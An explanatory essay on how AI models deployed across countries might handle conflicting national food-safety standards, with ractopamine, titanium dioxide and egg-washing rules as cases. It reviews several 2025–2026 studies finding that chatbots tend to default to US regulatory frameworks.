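# How globally deployed AI models should handle conflicting national safety standards

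## What does it mean for two safety standards to conflict?

A globally deployed model is an AI model that a company offers to users in many countries from one set of trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Its users live under different food, drug and consumer laws, and the authorities behind those laws often disagree about what is safe. Any answer about whether something is safe relies on someone's standard, even when that standard is unstated, so developers have to decide whose standard the model should use.

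People in Chicago, Lyon and Chengdu might all ask the same model whether it is safe to eat pork from pigs fed ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs grow faster and leaner. Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a drug that acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, and a large enough dose speeds up the human heart.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ractopamine for pig feed in *New Animal Drugs for Use in Animal Feeds; Ractopamine Hydrochloride* (2000). In February 2025 it refused a request to withdraw that approval, saying that US residue limits meet the legal standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The quotation comes from the Center for Food Safety's *Petition for Reconsideration* (2025). The Center wants the drug off the market, so it had no obvious motive to overstate the agency's confidence.

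The European position is closer to "nobody has shown that the meat is safe". EU law bans beta-agonists in food animals, apart from some therapeutic uses, and the ban covers imported meat. When EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, reviewed the evidence in 2009, its experts found the human data too weak to support any safe daily intake, but they did not find that eating the meat harms people.

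China bans ractopamine, and two sources give different reasons. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported in 2009 that China had prohibited the drug in 2002 because of possible health risks to humans. According to the National Pork Producers Council (2026), the American industry's lobby, China bans the drug at home because farmers might abuse it if it were legal, and therefore requires US pork to test free of it. The lobby is not neutral, but the reason it attributes to China is coherent and would hold even if small residues were harmless.

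So the three users could get three different answers, each accurately reporting the local authority's position. It is less clear that the answers contradict one another. The FDA and EFSA do disagree, since the FDA considers the evidence good enough and EFSA does not. China's concern about its own farmers has little to do with that question.

### Fact, policy and law

An authority's statement about safety can contain a claim of fact, a choice of policy and a legal rule, and the word "safe" tends to obscure which is meant. A claim of fact concerns what happens in the body, such as whether a given dose raises the heart rate. A choice of policy concerns how much risk or doubt to accept. A legal rule concerns what people may do, for example whether a butcher may sell a product. The FDA's phrase contains all three. The factual claim is that residues at the permitted level are unlikely to hurt anyone.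 The policy choice is to accept "reasonable" certainty rather than require something nearer to proof. The legal rule is that farmers may use the drug because the limits meet that standard.

A model has reason to treat each of them differently. Facts about the body are the same in every country. If a model tells the user in Chicago that the residues are harmless and the user in Lyon that they are dangerous, it has told at least one of them something false, even if it was deferring to the local authority. Exposure does vary, though, so the same residue can carry more risk in one country than in another. In 2020 Taiwan set tighter limits than the international ones for certain parts of the pig because, as Focus Taiwan reported, people there eat relatively large amounts of them. Such differences in exposure are also facts, and a model can explain them to users in any country.

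Evidence alone cannot settle a choice of policy, because two governments can agree on the odds of harm and still disagree about whether those odds are too high. Unlike a software company, a government has standing to make that choice for its population. The person asking also has a say, at least over what she eats. She may want to be more or less careful than her government, but she can only do that if she knows there is a choice.

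Laws vary by place, and a model has to report them as they are. A ban can be foolish and still be the law, and a model that omits it because the scientific evidence for it looks weak gives an importer bad advice. The prohibition listed in *China #2775 (v.4)* (2024), China's own notification to the World Trade Organization, covers imports of the drug itself. The requirement that pork test negative is separate. Both bind traders, but it would be wrong to report either as "it is illegal to eat this".

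Even a scientific opinion can mix fact with policy. In its conclusions, reposted by the farming website Engormix, EFSA remarks that a no-effect level based on the drug's pharmacological effects must allow for "subjective discomfort", however brief, as well as for clinically relevant effects. It also takes the view that a larger safety margin should not make up for missing data. Toxicologists are well placed to hold such views, but the first is partly a judgment about what counts as harm, and the second is partly a judgment about how to act in doubt. Another panel could decide both differently without being wrong about how the drug affects the heart.

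### The vocabulary of food safety

Regulators distinguish a *hazard*, which is something that can cause harm, from *risk*, which is how likely and how severe the harm is at a given exposure. The international definition, published by FAO (the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization), makes risk a function of probability and severity. Ractopamine is a hazard. The Center for Food Safety and its fellow petitioners say that only one human study, which began with six men, was done before US approval. In that study, heart rates rose to a clinically significant degree at 40 milligrams, and an FDA medical officer saw cardiovascular effects from 10 milligrams upwards. The US limit for pork muscle, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 556.570* (2019), is 0.05 parts per million, or 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. A person would have to eat some 200 kilograms of pork at that limit to take in 10 milligrams.

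That suggests one chop poses very little risk to a healthy adult. But the same medical officer concluded in 1998 that the study did not give adequate assurance about the safety of the levels expected in meat, partly because a single dose shows little about the effects of eating the meat for years.

A *risk assessment* is the scientific estimate of how much harm a substance or practice may cause. EFSA describes it as four steps. For ractopamine, assessors roughly establish that the drug can speed up the heart (hazard identification), look for the dose at which it starts to do so (hazard characterisation), estimate how much residue people eat (exposure assessment), and put the dose and the exposure together (risk characterisation). *Risk management* is the decision about what to permit, limit or ban in light of that estimate, such as the FDA's decision to keep ractopamine on the market.

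Two numbers connect the assessment to the butcher's counter. The *acceptable daily intake*, or ADI, is the amount of a substance, per kilogram of body weight, judged safe to consume every day for life. The American ADI for ractopamine is 1.25 micrograms, so someone who weighs 60 kilograms could take in 75 micrograms a day. The *maximum residue limit*, or MRL, is the highest concentration of a drug or pesticide residue allowed in a food; the 0.05 parts per million for pork muscle is an example, although US law calls it a tolerance. At that limit our 60-kilogram eater reaches the ADI with about a kilogram and a half of pork a day. (In practice it takes less, since the limit counts only the drug itself while the ADI counts its total residue.)

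The *appropriate level of protection* is the degree of safety a country chooses for its people. China accepts no *Salmonella* on the surface of whole cuts of pork, according to the National Pork Producers Council, a lobby that calls the rule unscientific. Such a rule implies a very high level of protection. The level of protection is distinct from the limit used to achieve it. A country where people eat a lot of pig offal may need a tighter limit to provide the same protection as a country where people rarely eat it. Different limits therefore do not prove that two countries want different degrees of safety.

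### The institutions

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) is the UN body through which governments adopt international food standards. FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) set it up, and it first met in 1963. It has 188 member countries plus the European Union, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are*. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014), the EU can vote on behalf of its member states, with one vote for each that is present and entitled to vote. The manual also says that Codex's purpose is to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade, two aims that can conflict. Codex produces standards, guidelines, codes of practice and residue limits, including limits for ractopamine that it adopted by a narrow vote in 2012. All of these are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law, as FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius*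 (2025) explains.

JECFA, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, assesses the safety of additives and veterinary drugs and advises Codex. The two UN agencies select its experts, and governments do not vote in it. JECFA proposed an acceptable daily intake (ADI) for ractopamine of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, but EFSA's experts said the human study could not support that figure. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* separate science from policy by assigning risk assessment to the expert bodies and risk management to the Commission and its committees. Governments can still submit evidence. FAO recorded that when Codex asked for another look at ractopamine, China supplied three study reports in December 2009 and another, on residues in pig tissues, the following May.

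The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a body of more than 160 governments that administers trade treaties and settles disputes under them. It does not write food standards. If one member complains that another's food rule breaks a treaty, a panel, which can consult scientific experts, hears the case and issues a ruling. The ruling binds the governments in the dispute, not shops or diners, and a government that loses and does not comply may face trade retaliation.

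The most important treaty for food is the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, which has been in force since January 1995. It binds every WTO member and covers food safety, animal health and plant health measures that affect trade. According to the WTO Secretariat's 1998 guide, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), each government keeps the right to choose its own level of protection, but it must base its rules on science, apply them only as far as health requires, and avoid arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail. A government may depart from Codex, but if its own rule restricts trade more, others can ask it for a scientific justification. The treaty does not cover rules that serve consumer interests or animal welfare.

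The familiar term "risk management" is missing from the law. Weiler and Cho (2006), in *The Law of Regional Economic Integration in the American Hemisphere*, point out that the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the concept, and they invite students to ask whether that was plausible. The distinction between assessing a risk and managing it is still useful, and Codex works by it, but it does not decide cases.

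### Three policies for a model

As a working definition, a standard is legitimate if a competent authority set it, a reasoned assessment supports it, and it is not a cover for another aim. It need not be the best standard available or the strictest, so two legitimate standards can apply to the same food. They conflict when an answer that is right by one would be wrong by the other. The hard part is often judging whether a given rule meets this definition. China committed to carrying out a risk assessment of ractopamine and, according to the National Pork Producers Council, has not completed it. That might count against the Chinese rule, or it might matter little if the rule is a response to farmers' conduct.

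A pig farmer can often satisfy two conflicting standards by following the stricter one. American producers who sell to China raise pigs under a US government program that keeps beta-agonists out of the feed. This adds some cost, but makes their pork lawful in both countries. A model asked whether pork from pigs fed beta-agonists is safe cannot resolve the conflict this way, because "yes" and "nobody has shown that it is" are different answers. It could follow one of three policies.

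Under a *single-regulator default*, the model applies one authority's standard to every user. If that authority is the FDA, the model tells users in Chicago, Lyon and Chengdu that the pork is safe within the US limits. If it is EFSA, the model tells them all that the evidence does not establish a safe level.

*Localization* means answering by the standard of the place where the user is or where the act takes effect. For example, a user in Lyon gets the European answer and a user in Chengdu gets the Chinese one. But the act may take effect somewhere other than where the user is. A farmer in Iowa who asks what to feed pigs bound for Shanghai needs China's rule.

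The remaining policy is *presenting the disagreement*, in which the model tells the user how and why authorities differ. All three users would learn that the FDA permits the drug within limits, that EFSA found the data too weak to set a safe intake, and that China prohibits it, along with the reasons each has given.

### What food can teach, and where it stops

Governments have argued publicly about food for decades, and the SPS Agreement requires them to notify each other of new rules that affect trade and to explain the reasons on request. The WTO Secretariat counted over 700 notifications in the treaty's first three years. Public records also show which governments changed a rule, under what pressure, and which refused. For example, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to allow U.S. ground beef* (2026) reports that Taiwan's ractopamine limits for beef and pork are to follow Codex, subject to Taiwan's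 own risk assessments, under a new trade deal that still needed the legislature's approval at the time. Few other subjects that people ask models about have this much documented disagreement between competent authorities. The disputes continue, and the US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers runs to more than 500 pages, over a third longer than the year before, according to Agri-Pulse (2026).

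The comparison is weak in one respect, because a WTO panel judges whether a government may keep a product out, while a model advises a person. A country can lose a case because its risk assessment was poor, but this does not show that the food is safe, and a model that reported the ruling as a finding of safety would mislead the user. Residue limits are also not written for any one person's body and medical history. The FDA has a report of someone with a history of heart failure who suffered heart problems after several meals of bacon. One report proves very little about ractopamine, but if a user mentions a heart condition, a good answer would take it into account, which a national standard cannot do.

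Trade case law is also skewed toward disputes over strict rules, because strict rules are what keep imports out. A country whose limits are too lax harms mainly its own people, and exporters have no reason to sue over that. The cases therefore offer much more guidance on when a rule is too strict than on when it is too lax. A model that answers the public has to account for both.

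## Whose standards do chatbots apply today?

When a user asks about a rule without naming a country, the model has to determine which country's rules apply. Four recent studies are relevant to how models do this, covering public services, brain scans, everyday questions and health claims on food packaging. None directly tests conflicting food standards, so anything they suggest about ractopamine is an inference.

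### Questions about public rules

The most direct test is *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026), an audit from Brown University published in June 2026. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. One prompt concerned food safety inspection and another product safety. The researchers gave each prompt in English and Chinese to seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

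They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before a conversation. Some runs had no system prompt, some had one telling the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely, and the rest had one telling it to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by hand, without knowing which model had written each one.

The label recorded whose framework an answer mainly used. An answer that listed federal tax brackets and mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as US. China had its own label, and a third covered any other single jurisdiction, such as the UK or the EU. Answers that compared at least two places without settling on one counted as "multiple". Answers that would fit anywhere, such as one saying that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates, counted as "generic". The last label was for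 refusals and answers that missed the topic.

When the system prompt required a single answer, the models used a US framework for 74.5% of the English prompts and a Chinese framework for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. With no system prompt, only about 24% of English answers used a US framework, averaged over the seven models, and most of the others compared countries or stayed generic. Requiring a single answer therefore roughly tripled the US share in English. It made almost no difference in Chinese, where about 51% of answers already used a Chinese framework with no system prompt.

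Models did not consistently favor the standards of their developer's country. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models used a US framework for 81.1% of English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the American models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never used a US framework for a Chinese prompt, in 180 attempts each. All seven models favored US frameworks more in English than in Chinese, whatever the system prompt.

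This is a crude form of localization that uses language as a proxy for location. It fails anyone who writes in one country's language and lives under another country's rules, which includes most immigrants. It would also fail on ractopamine for a user in Taipei who writes in Chinese, because Taiwan accepts pork with residues below its limits and mainland China does not.

The labelling seems sound enough. A second coder labelled 150 of the answers and chose the same label for 125 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78. The prompts are a bigger limitation because they are bare noun phrases, whereas real users give hints about where they live and can correct a wrong guess. Companies may also add hidden instructions to the models they serve, so the audit describes the products people use and cannot isolate the effect of language on the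 underlying model.

A generic answer to a safety question is also not necessarily neutral. If a model says that residues are harmless "within regulatory limits", an annotator would probably label the answer generic because it names no country, even though it relies on some regulator's limits. The audit may therefore understate how often models adopt a national standard without saying so.

### Questions about patients

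Medical societies in different countries give different advice about which scan a patient needs, even though bodies work the same way everywhere. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI. The difference is partly practical, since the scan has to suit the machines a hospital has and the treatment that comes next.

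*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 30 invented cases. In each case, an American guideline conflicts with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society over whether, when, how or by what protocol to scan. The prompts did not mention any guideline. Each model's answers matched the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases.

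With so few cases, the underlying rate for each model could plausibly lie anywhere between about 74% and 97%. The result also applies only to conflicts, because the researchers picked cases where the guidelines disagree. It does not mean that nine in ten medical answers are American in some way that matters. The researchers also did not try to establish which guideline in each pair gives patients better care. The American advice may be better in some cases. That seems unlikely to explain 27 out of 30, but the study cannot rule it out.

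The researchers then gave the model each case twice and named the guideline to follow, once the American one and once the other. Overall accuracy was 56.7% for o3, 55.0% for Mistral and 58.3% for DeepSeek, but it differed widely between American guidelines and the rest. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

| What the model received | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
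| Name of the US guideline | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Name of the non-US guideline | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Name of the US guideline, with web search | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Name of the non-US guideline, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Full text of the US guideline | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Full text of the non-US guideline | 27 | 24 | 26 |

The result in the second row is arguably more worrying than the original bias. A doctor can correct a bad default by naming the guideline she works under, but only if the model can recall what the guideline contains. When told to follow a non-American guideline, these models did so correctly about a third of the time. Supplying the full text as a PDF mostly fixed this, presumably because the model could then read the guideline instead of recalling it. According to the abstract, every model then scored above 90% overall, but the detailed results give 95.0% for o3, 90.0% for DeepSeek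 and 86.7% for Mistral.

Medical training did not remove the bias either. The team also tested MedGemma 1.5, a small model for medical text and images that Google released in January 2026. In English, 19 of its 30 answers followed the American guideline, none followed the other guideline, and 11 matched neither. When told to use a non-American guideline by name, it did so in one of 30 attempts.

If chatbots handle food standards the way they handle scanning guidelines, a developer who wants users in Lyon to get the European answer will probably have to give the model the European text. A model told only to "follow EFSA" might give an American limit and label it European, which is worse than giving one labeled correctly because the user has no reason to doubt the label.

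### Why language mattered for rules but hardly for scans

When Bazerbachi and colleagues translated their cases into French, o3 still followed the American guideline in 26 cases, DeepSeek in 25 and Mistral in 24. In the Brown audit, by contrast, changing the language alone changed which country's standards the chatbots applied.

Neither team isolated a cause, but it may lie in the subject matter. A specific answer about unemployment insurance has to describe some country's scheme, and the language of the question is the only clue to which country is meant. Wang and Suresh suggest that Chinese terms for institutions appear mostly in text about mainland China, and that English terms such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies. A model trained on such text would learn to associate the terms with those countries.

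English dominates the medical research literature, and American work dominates the English part. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which 30.6% of citations went to US research. No other country's research reached 15%, even in its own national guidelines. A chatbot asked about a headache in French therefore draws on much the same literature as one asked in English. The researchers also blame the human raters who score answers during training, many of whom they think judge by American norms.

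Still, the comparison is loose because the two studies differ in more than subject. One used Chinese and the other French, and nobody has tested the scanning cases in Chinese or the unemployment question in French. Wang and Suresh's Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, the script of mainland China and Singapore but not of Taiwan or Hong Kong, so they carry a geographical hint that English lacks. The Brown models could also answer in generalities, whereas a doctor asking which scan to order needs the name of a scan.

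Food raises both kinds of question. "Can I sell this pork?" resembles the question about unemployment insurance, and "Is this pork safe to eat?" resembles the one about scans. If both patterns hold for food, a user writing in Chinese could get China's ban in reply to the legal question and the FDA's view in reply to the safety question. This could happen within one conversation, with no sign that the chatbot had switched authorities. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

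### Everyday questions and food labels

Those studies used prompts that researchers had written. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,077 English questions that people had typed into chatbots, in fields such as health, money and law. It evaluated answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on several criteria, including US bias.

An answer failed on US bias if it treated American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as universal when nothing in the question pointed to a country. The scoring rule lists the FDA among its examples, so an answer that quoted the FDA's ractopamine limit would fail unless it said the limit was American. The failure rate was 9.13% without web search and 13.13% with it.

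These rates are lower than the Brown audit's 74.5%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the collected questions, such as "Foods high in protein", have no national element, and an answer to one of those passes unless it brings in an American authority. The rate is presumably higher among questions where the country matters. The measurement is also shaky. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, did the scoring, and when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check it, they agreed poorly on whether an answer was unduly American. Their kappa on this criterion was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, compared with 0.79 for all the criteria together.

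Web search can help a model find a standard that someone has named, but it does little to help the model choose one. In the radiology test, search raised o3's score on non-American guidelines from 11 to 24, but o3 had been told which guideline to look for. In Ceron and colleagues' test, the models weren't told which country mattered, and only Gemini became significantly less US-centred with search on.

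*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) is the study closest to food regulation but the least informative about conflicting standards. Garg and Fetzer asked seven models, in 21 languages, whether the evidence supported each of 1,975 nutrition and health claims that the British or EU registers list as authorised for use on food. Accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but about 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian.

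Regulators had approved every claim on the list, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The test measures how often a model agrees with a British or European approval and cannot show whether the model would recognise a claim that regulators had rejected. Garg and Fetzer also did not look for claims on which regulators elsewhere disagree. Their results do suggest that models convey the same official position less reliably to Persian speakers than to English speakers, even when standards do not conflict.

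Garg and Fetzer ran a second test on 9,088 mostly American public-health claims that journalists had checked, and the models got between 28% and 44% wrong. After an informal look at the errors, they thought that models did well on short statements attributed to one source, such as "The CDC says", and badly on long, hedged summaries of research. If so, models may represent some regulators' positions less accurately than others. The FDA's conclusion on ractopamine fits in a short sentence, but EFSA's is that the human data cannot support a safe daily intake, which a model may reduce to "unsafe" or leave out.

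### How old the models are

None of these results come from the latest models. Bazerbachi and colleagues queried their three main models in March and April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give August 2026 as the date for removing o3 from ChatGPT. Garg and Fetzer's models are about as old or older, and OpenAI removed the most capable of them, GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Brown audit and the test on real questions are more current, since both include GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. But OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship that July, and newer models have come out since.

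There is little evidence that newer models default to US standards less often. Across all three system prompts in the Brown audit, GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English prompts, the lowest rate among the American models. Gemini 3 Flash, another recent model, had the highest rate, at 54%. Llama 3.1 8B, by far the oldest of the four, used one for 49%.

### What the developers ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to prefer American standards. Both publish documents on how their models should behave, and the general rules in them discourage the defaults that researchers have measured.

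OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, state those assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for outside developers, suggests that a model respond to an ambiguous question by asking one to three precise questions or offering two or three readings with clearly labelled assumptions. An answer that applies American unemployment law without saying so does not follow this advice.

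Wang and Suresh acknowledge that constant questions tire users and that newcomers to a country may not know the terms they need. They still advise models to ask or to give a brief warning about scope, and to state the assumed country at the start if they answer anyway. This works well for legal questions, because a model can look up the relevant law once a user says she is in Lyon. It helps less with safety questions, because her location determines which authority regulates her food but not whether the residue would hurt her.

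OpenAI's rule on objectivity, "Assume an objective point of view", is more useful there. It requires the model to describe the significant positions fairly where reliable sources disagree and to make clear how much support each has. For ractopamine, that is close to presenting the disagreement. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rule among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version, so explicit instructions from a developer or user can override it. A French supermarket could therefore tell its shopping assistant to answer by EU rules alone, which seems reasonable as long as customers know it. In ChatGPT itself, localization may override the rule only to comply with the law.

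OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its summary of the changes covers teenagers, false or unsupported premises, outdated guidance, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes". The summary does not mention the rules on objectivity or assumptions, which suggests that neither changed in substance.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the strength of the evidence, even where this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. On ractopamine, a calibrated model could report the FDA's conclusion but express less confidence in it than the FDA does, because few people took part in the human study. It could also tell a user in Lyon that a European ban is not evidence of harm.

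OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

Even perfect compliance would solve only part of the problem, because calibration helps with claims of fact but not with the policy choice of how much certainty consumers deserve.

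Calibration may also be harder than the rule implies. A model judges the strength of evidence partly from its training text, which the radiology study suggests is heavily American. It could follow a rule to weigh the evidence for itself and still mistake the American position for what the evidence shows.

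## Why do competent regulators disagree about the same food?

A model that weighs the evidence for itself first has to work out whether the regulators disagree about the evidence. Two agencies may interpret the same studies differently, or they may regulate foods that share a name but are produced or handled differently before sale. One agency may demand more certainty than the other, or have an aim that has little to do with consumers' health. Each cause calls for a different kind of answer, and real disputes tend to involve more than one.

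### Titanium dioxide: different readings of the evidence

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment, called E171 on European labels, that manufacturers put in sweets, chewing gum, icing and sauces. For decades regulators treated it as inert because almost all of it passes through the gut. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed it in 2016 and found no concern about genotoxicity (damage to DNA). But EFSA's *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the pigment "can no longer be considered as safe" in food.

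The EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive, effective 7 August 2022. The ban also binds manufacturers in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the United Kingdom, according to the *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) by the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British authorities. If a confectioner says only that she is "in the UK", a model doesn't have enough information to tell her which law applies.

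EFSA reversed its position partly because it changed which studies it counted. The pigment whitens food because particles and clumps about 200 to 300 nanometres across scatter light. Nanoparticles, which are smaller than 100 nanometres, are transparent and don't work as a pigment, but food-grade powder always contains some. In 2018 EFSA extended its nanotechnology guidance to materials in which nanoparticles are a minority, so in 2021 the panel considered experiments on pure titanium dioxide nanoparticles. It gave little weight to experiments on particles under 30 nanometres, which make up about 1% or less of the particles in E171.

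From this larger body of work, Younes and colleagues concluded that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, though not cause gene mutations. They could not identify a particle size at which the effect stopped, or tell whether some dose was too low to cause it, so they could not set a safe daily intake. They did not find that E171 harms people. In a large experiment that followed rats across generations, they saw no effect on reproduction or development at doses up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

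Four later reviews came out the other way:

- Health Canada's *State of the Science of Titanium Dioxide (TiO2) as a Food Additive* (2022)
- FSANZ's *Titanium Dioxide as a Food Additive* (2022), from the joint food standards agency of Australia and New Zealand
- the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives' *Evaluation of certain food additives*, from JECFA's meeting in late 2023
- the British statement of 2024.

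All four relied mainly on experiments with food-grade pigment or a very similar material, preferably mixed into feed. Health Canada ranked 200 experimental exposures and judged only 19 highly relevant and 137 of limited relevance.

| Review | Experiments on pure nanoparticles | Damage to DNA | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younes and colleagues (EFSA) | Counted, mainly those above 30 nm | Concern not ruled out | No longer safe as an additive |
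| Health Canada | Limited relevance, with rare exceptions | None shown in animals, but few studies | No compelling health concern |
| FSANZ | Limited relevance | No evidence from food-grade pigment, but more animal studies desirable | No evidence of concern from diet |
| Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives | Reviewed, then set aside as not relevant | No convincing evidence, but test methods limited | No numerical limit on intake needed |
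| Committee on Toxicity (UK) | Reviewed, but conclusions rest mainly on food-grade pigment | Risk low | Risk to health unlikely |

Experiments on the rat colon show why the choice of studies mattered. In 2017 Bettini and colleagues, a French team, broke up clumps of E171 with ultrasound and gave it to rats in drinking water. According to FSANZ, 4 of the 11 rats on 10 milligrams per kilogram a day developed small clusters of abnormal glands, a possible early step towards cancer, and none of the untreated rats did. Two later experiments mixed E171 into feed at much higher doses and found no such effect, although in one of them a technical fault hid part of the colon from view.

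The four later reviews gave more weight to the feeding experiments because people eat the pigment in food, where proteins coat the particles and the clumps mostly hold together. They therefore treated a feeding experiment that showed no harm as reassuring. Younes and colleagues were unsure how many free nanoparticles the rats in those experiments had been exposed to, and suspected that clumping may have hidden the hazard.

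Part of this argument is about whether food companies disperse the pigment with ultrasound, which would make the French experiment more realistic. According to Health Canada, British advisers heard that EFSA's panel had indications that companies do this. Two trade associations told Health Canada that companies do not. Factory visits could presumably settle the question.

The later reviewers also had information that EFSA lacked. In the 1970s the US National Cancer Institute fed titanium dioxide to rats and mice for two years and found no sign that it caused cancer, but nobody knew how closely the powder resembled modern E171. After EFSA's opinion, industry had leftover samples measured. Between 20% and 44% of the particles were nanoparticles, similar to today's food additive, and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives accepted the study as adequate. The committee also had a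 new rat experiment suggesting that less than 0.00075% of a dose reaches the blood. EFSA had used mouse data to estimate that the figure was "probably not greater than 0.5%".

The four-to-one split is weaker support than it sounds, because the four reviews drew on many of the same experiments, and manufacturers commissioned several of the most important ones. The split also does not show that one side was incompetent, since Diane Benford and Maria Jose Frutos Fernandez are both listed as authors on the EFSA opinion and both took part in the JECFA meeting. Still, the later reviews seem more convincing on the narrower question of whether the pigment harms people in the form they eat, because they had more data, gathered under conditions closer to a meal.

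The United States allows titanium dioxide at up to 1% of a food's weight, according to the FDA's *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods*. Campaign groups petitioned the agency to end that permission, and CSPI's *Public health groups urge FDA to cancel approval of titanium dioxide* quotes one of them as saying the law gives the FDA 180 days to decide. The FDA filed the petition in April 2023 and was still reviewing it in June 2026. In March 2024, it published a web page that cited JECFA's findings and defended the additive more strongly than before, according to *FDA publishes stance on titanium dioxide in food* (2024), a post on the law-firm blog Daily Intake. A model should say that the United States still permits the additive but that the permission is under challenge.

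### Eggs: different local conditions

American and European rules on eggs appear to contradict each other. The US Department of Agriculture requires washing for the eggs it grades, and American producers wash nearly all the eggs sold in supermarkets. An FDA rule also requires all but the smallest farms to keep eggs at or below 45°F (7°C) starting 36 hours after laying. EU marketing rules generally forbid washing Class A eggs, the top grade and the one sold in European shops. Most of those shops don't refrigerate them.

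Both systems defend against *Salmonella*. An infected hen can pass the bacteria into an egg before the shell forms, or they can get in later from droppings on the shell, through its thousands of tiny pores. The hen coats the shell with a thin protein layer, the cuticle, that plugs most of these pores.

Washing removes dirt and most of the bacteria on the surface, but it can damage the cuticle and leave the shell wet, and bacteria move through pores more easily in water. An egg placed in cooler water contracts and can draw water in, so American rules require the wash water to be warmer than the egg. The American system then depends on refrigeration, because *Salmonella* hardly grows at those temperatures.

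The European system keeps the cuticle intact by banning washing, which also gives farmers a reason to keep eggs clean. It relies on clean nests, testing flocks and, in many countries, vaccinating hens, which also reduces infection inside the egg. When a cold egg moves into a warm room, water condenses on the shell and can help bacteria get in. European rules therefore avoid chilling eggs before sale, but they require the pack to advise customers to keep them chilled after purchase, when the eggs are less likely to go in and out of the cold.

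Regulators on both sides could accept this account of the egg and still keep their own rules. Each rule is part of a system, and adopting one rule without the rest could do harm. For example, an American might read that Europeans leave eggs on the counter and do the same with a washed egg. Washing has removed some of the cuticle's protection, and the egg is no longer refrigerated to make up for that loss.

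The right storage advice therefore depends on whether the egg has been washed or chilled. A washed or chilled egg should stay in the refrigerator. An unwashed egg from an unrefrigerated shelf can be kept somewhere cool for a while, though the refrigerator is still better at home, and once refrigerated it should stay there. The user's country is only a rough guide to which kind of egg she has. Someone in Ohio with hens in the garden has unwashed eggs, and Sweden has long allowed some packing centres to wash eggs. A model can ask whether the eggs were washed or refrigerated when she got them, or give advice for both cases.

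In 2017 the UK's Food Standards Agency said pregnant women, infants and older people could eat lightly cooked eggs that carried the British Lion mark, which requires hens to be vaccinated. The FDA tells people to cook eggs until the yolk is firm. The British advice doesn't cover unmarked eggs, so a pregnant woman who has them shouldn't rely on it, even in London.

### Different tolerance for error

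Regulators can also agree on roughly what the evidence shows but disagree about whether it is good enough. Philosophers call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

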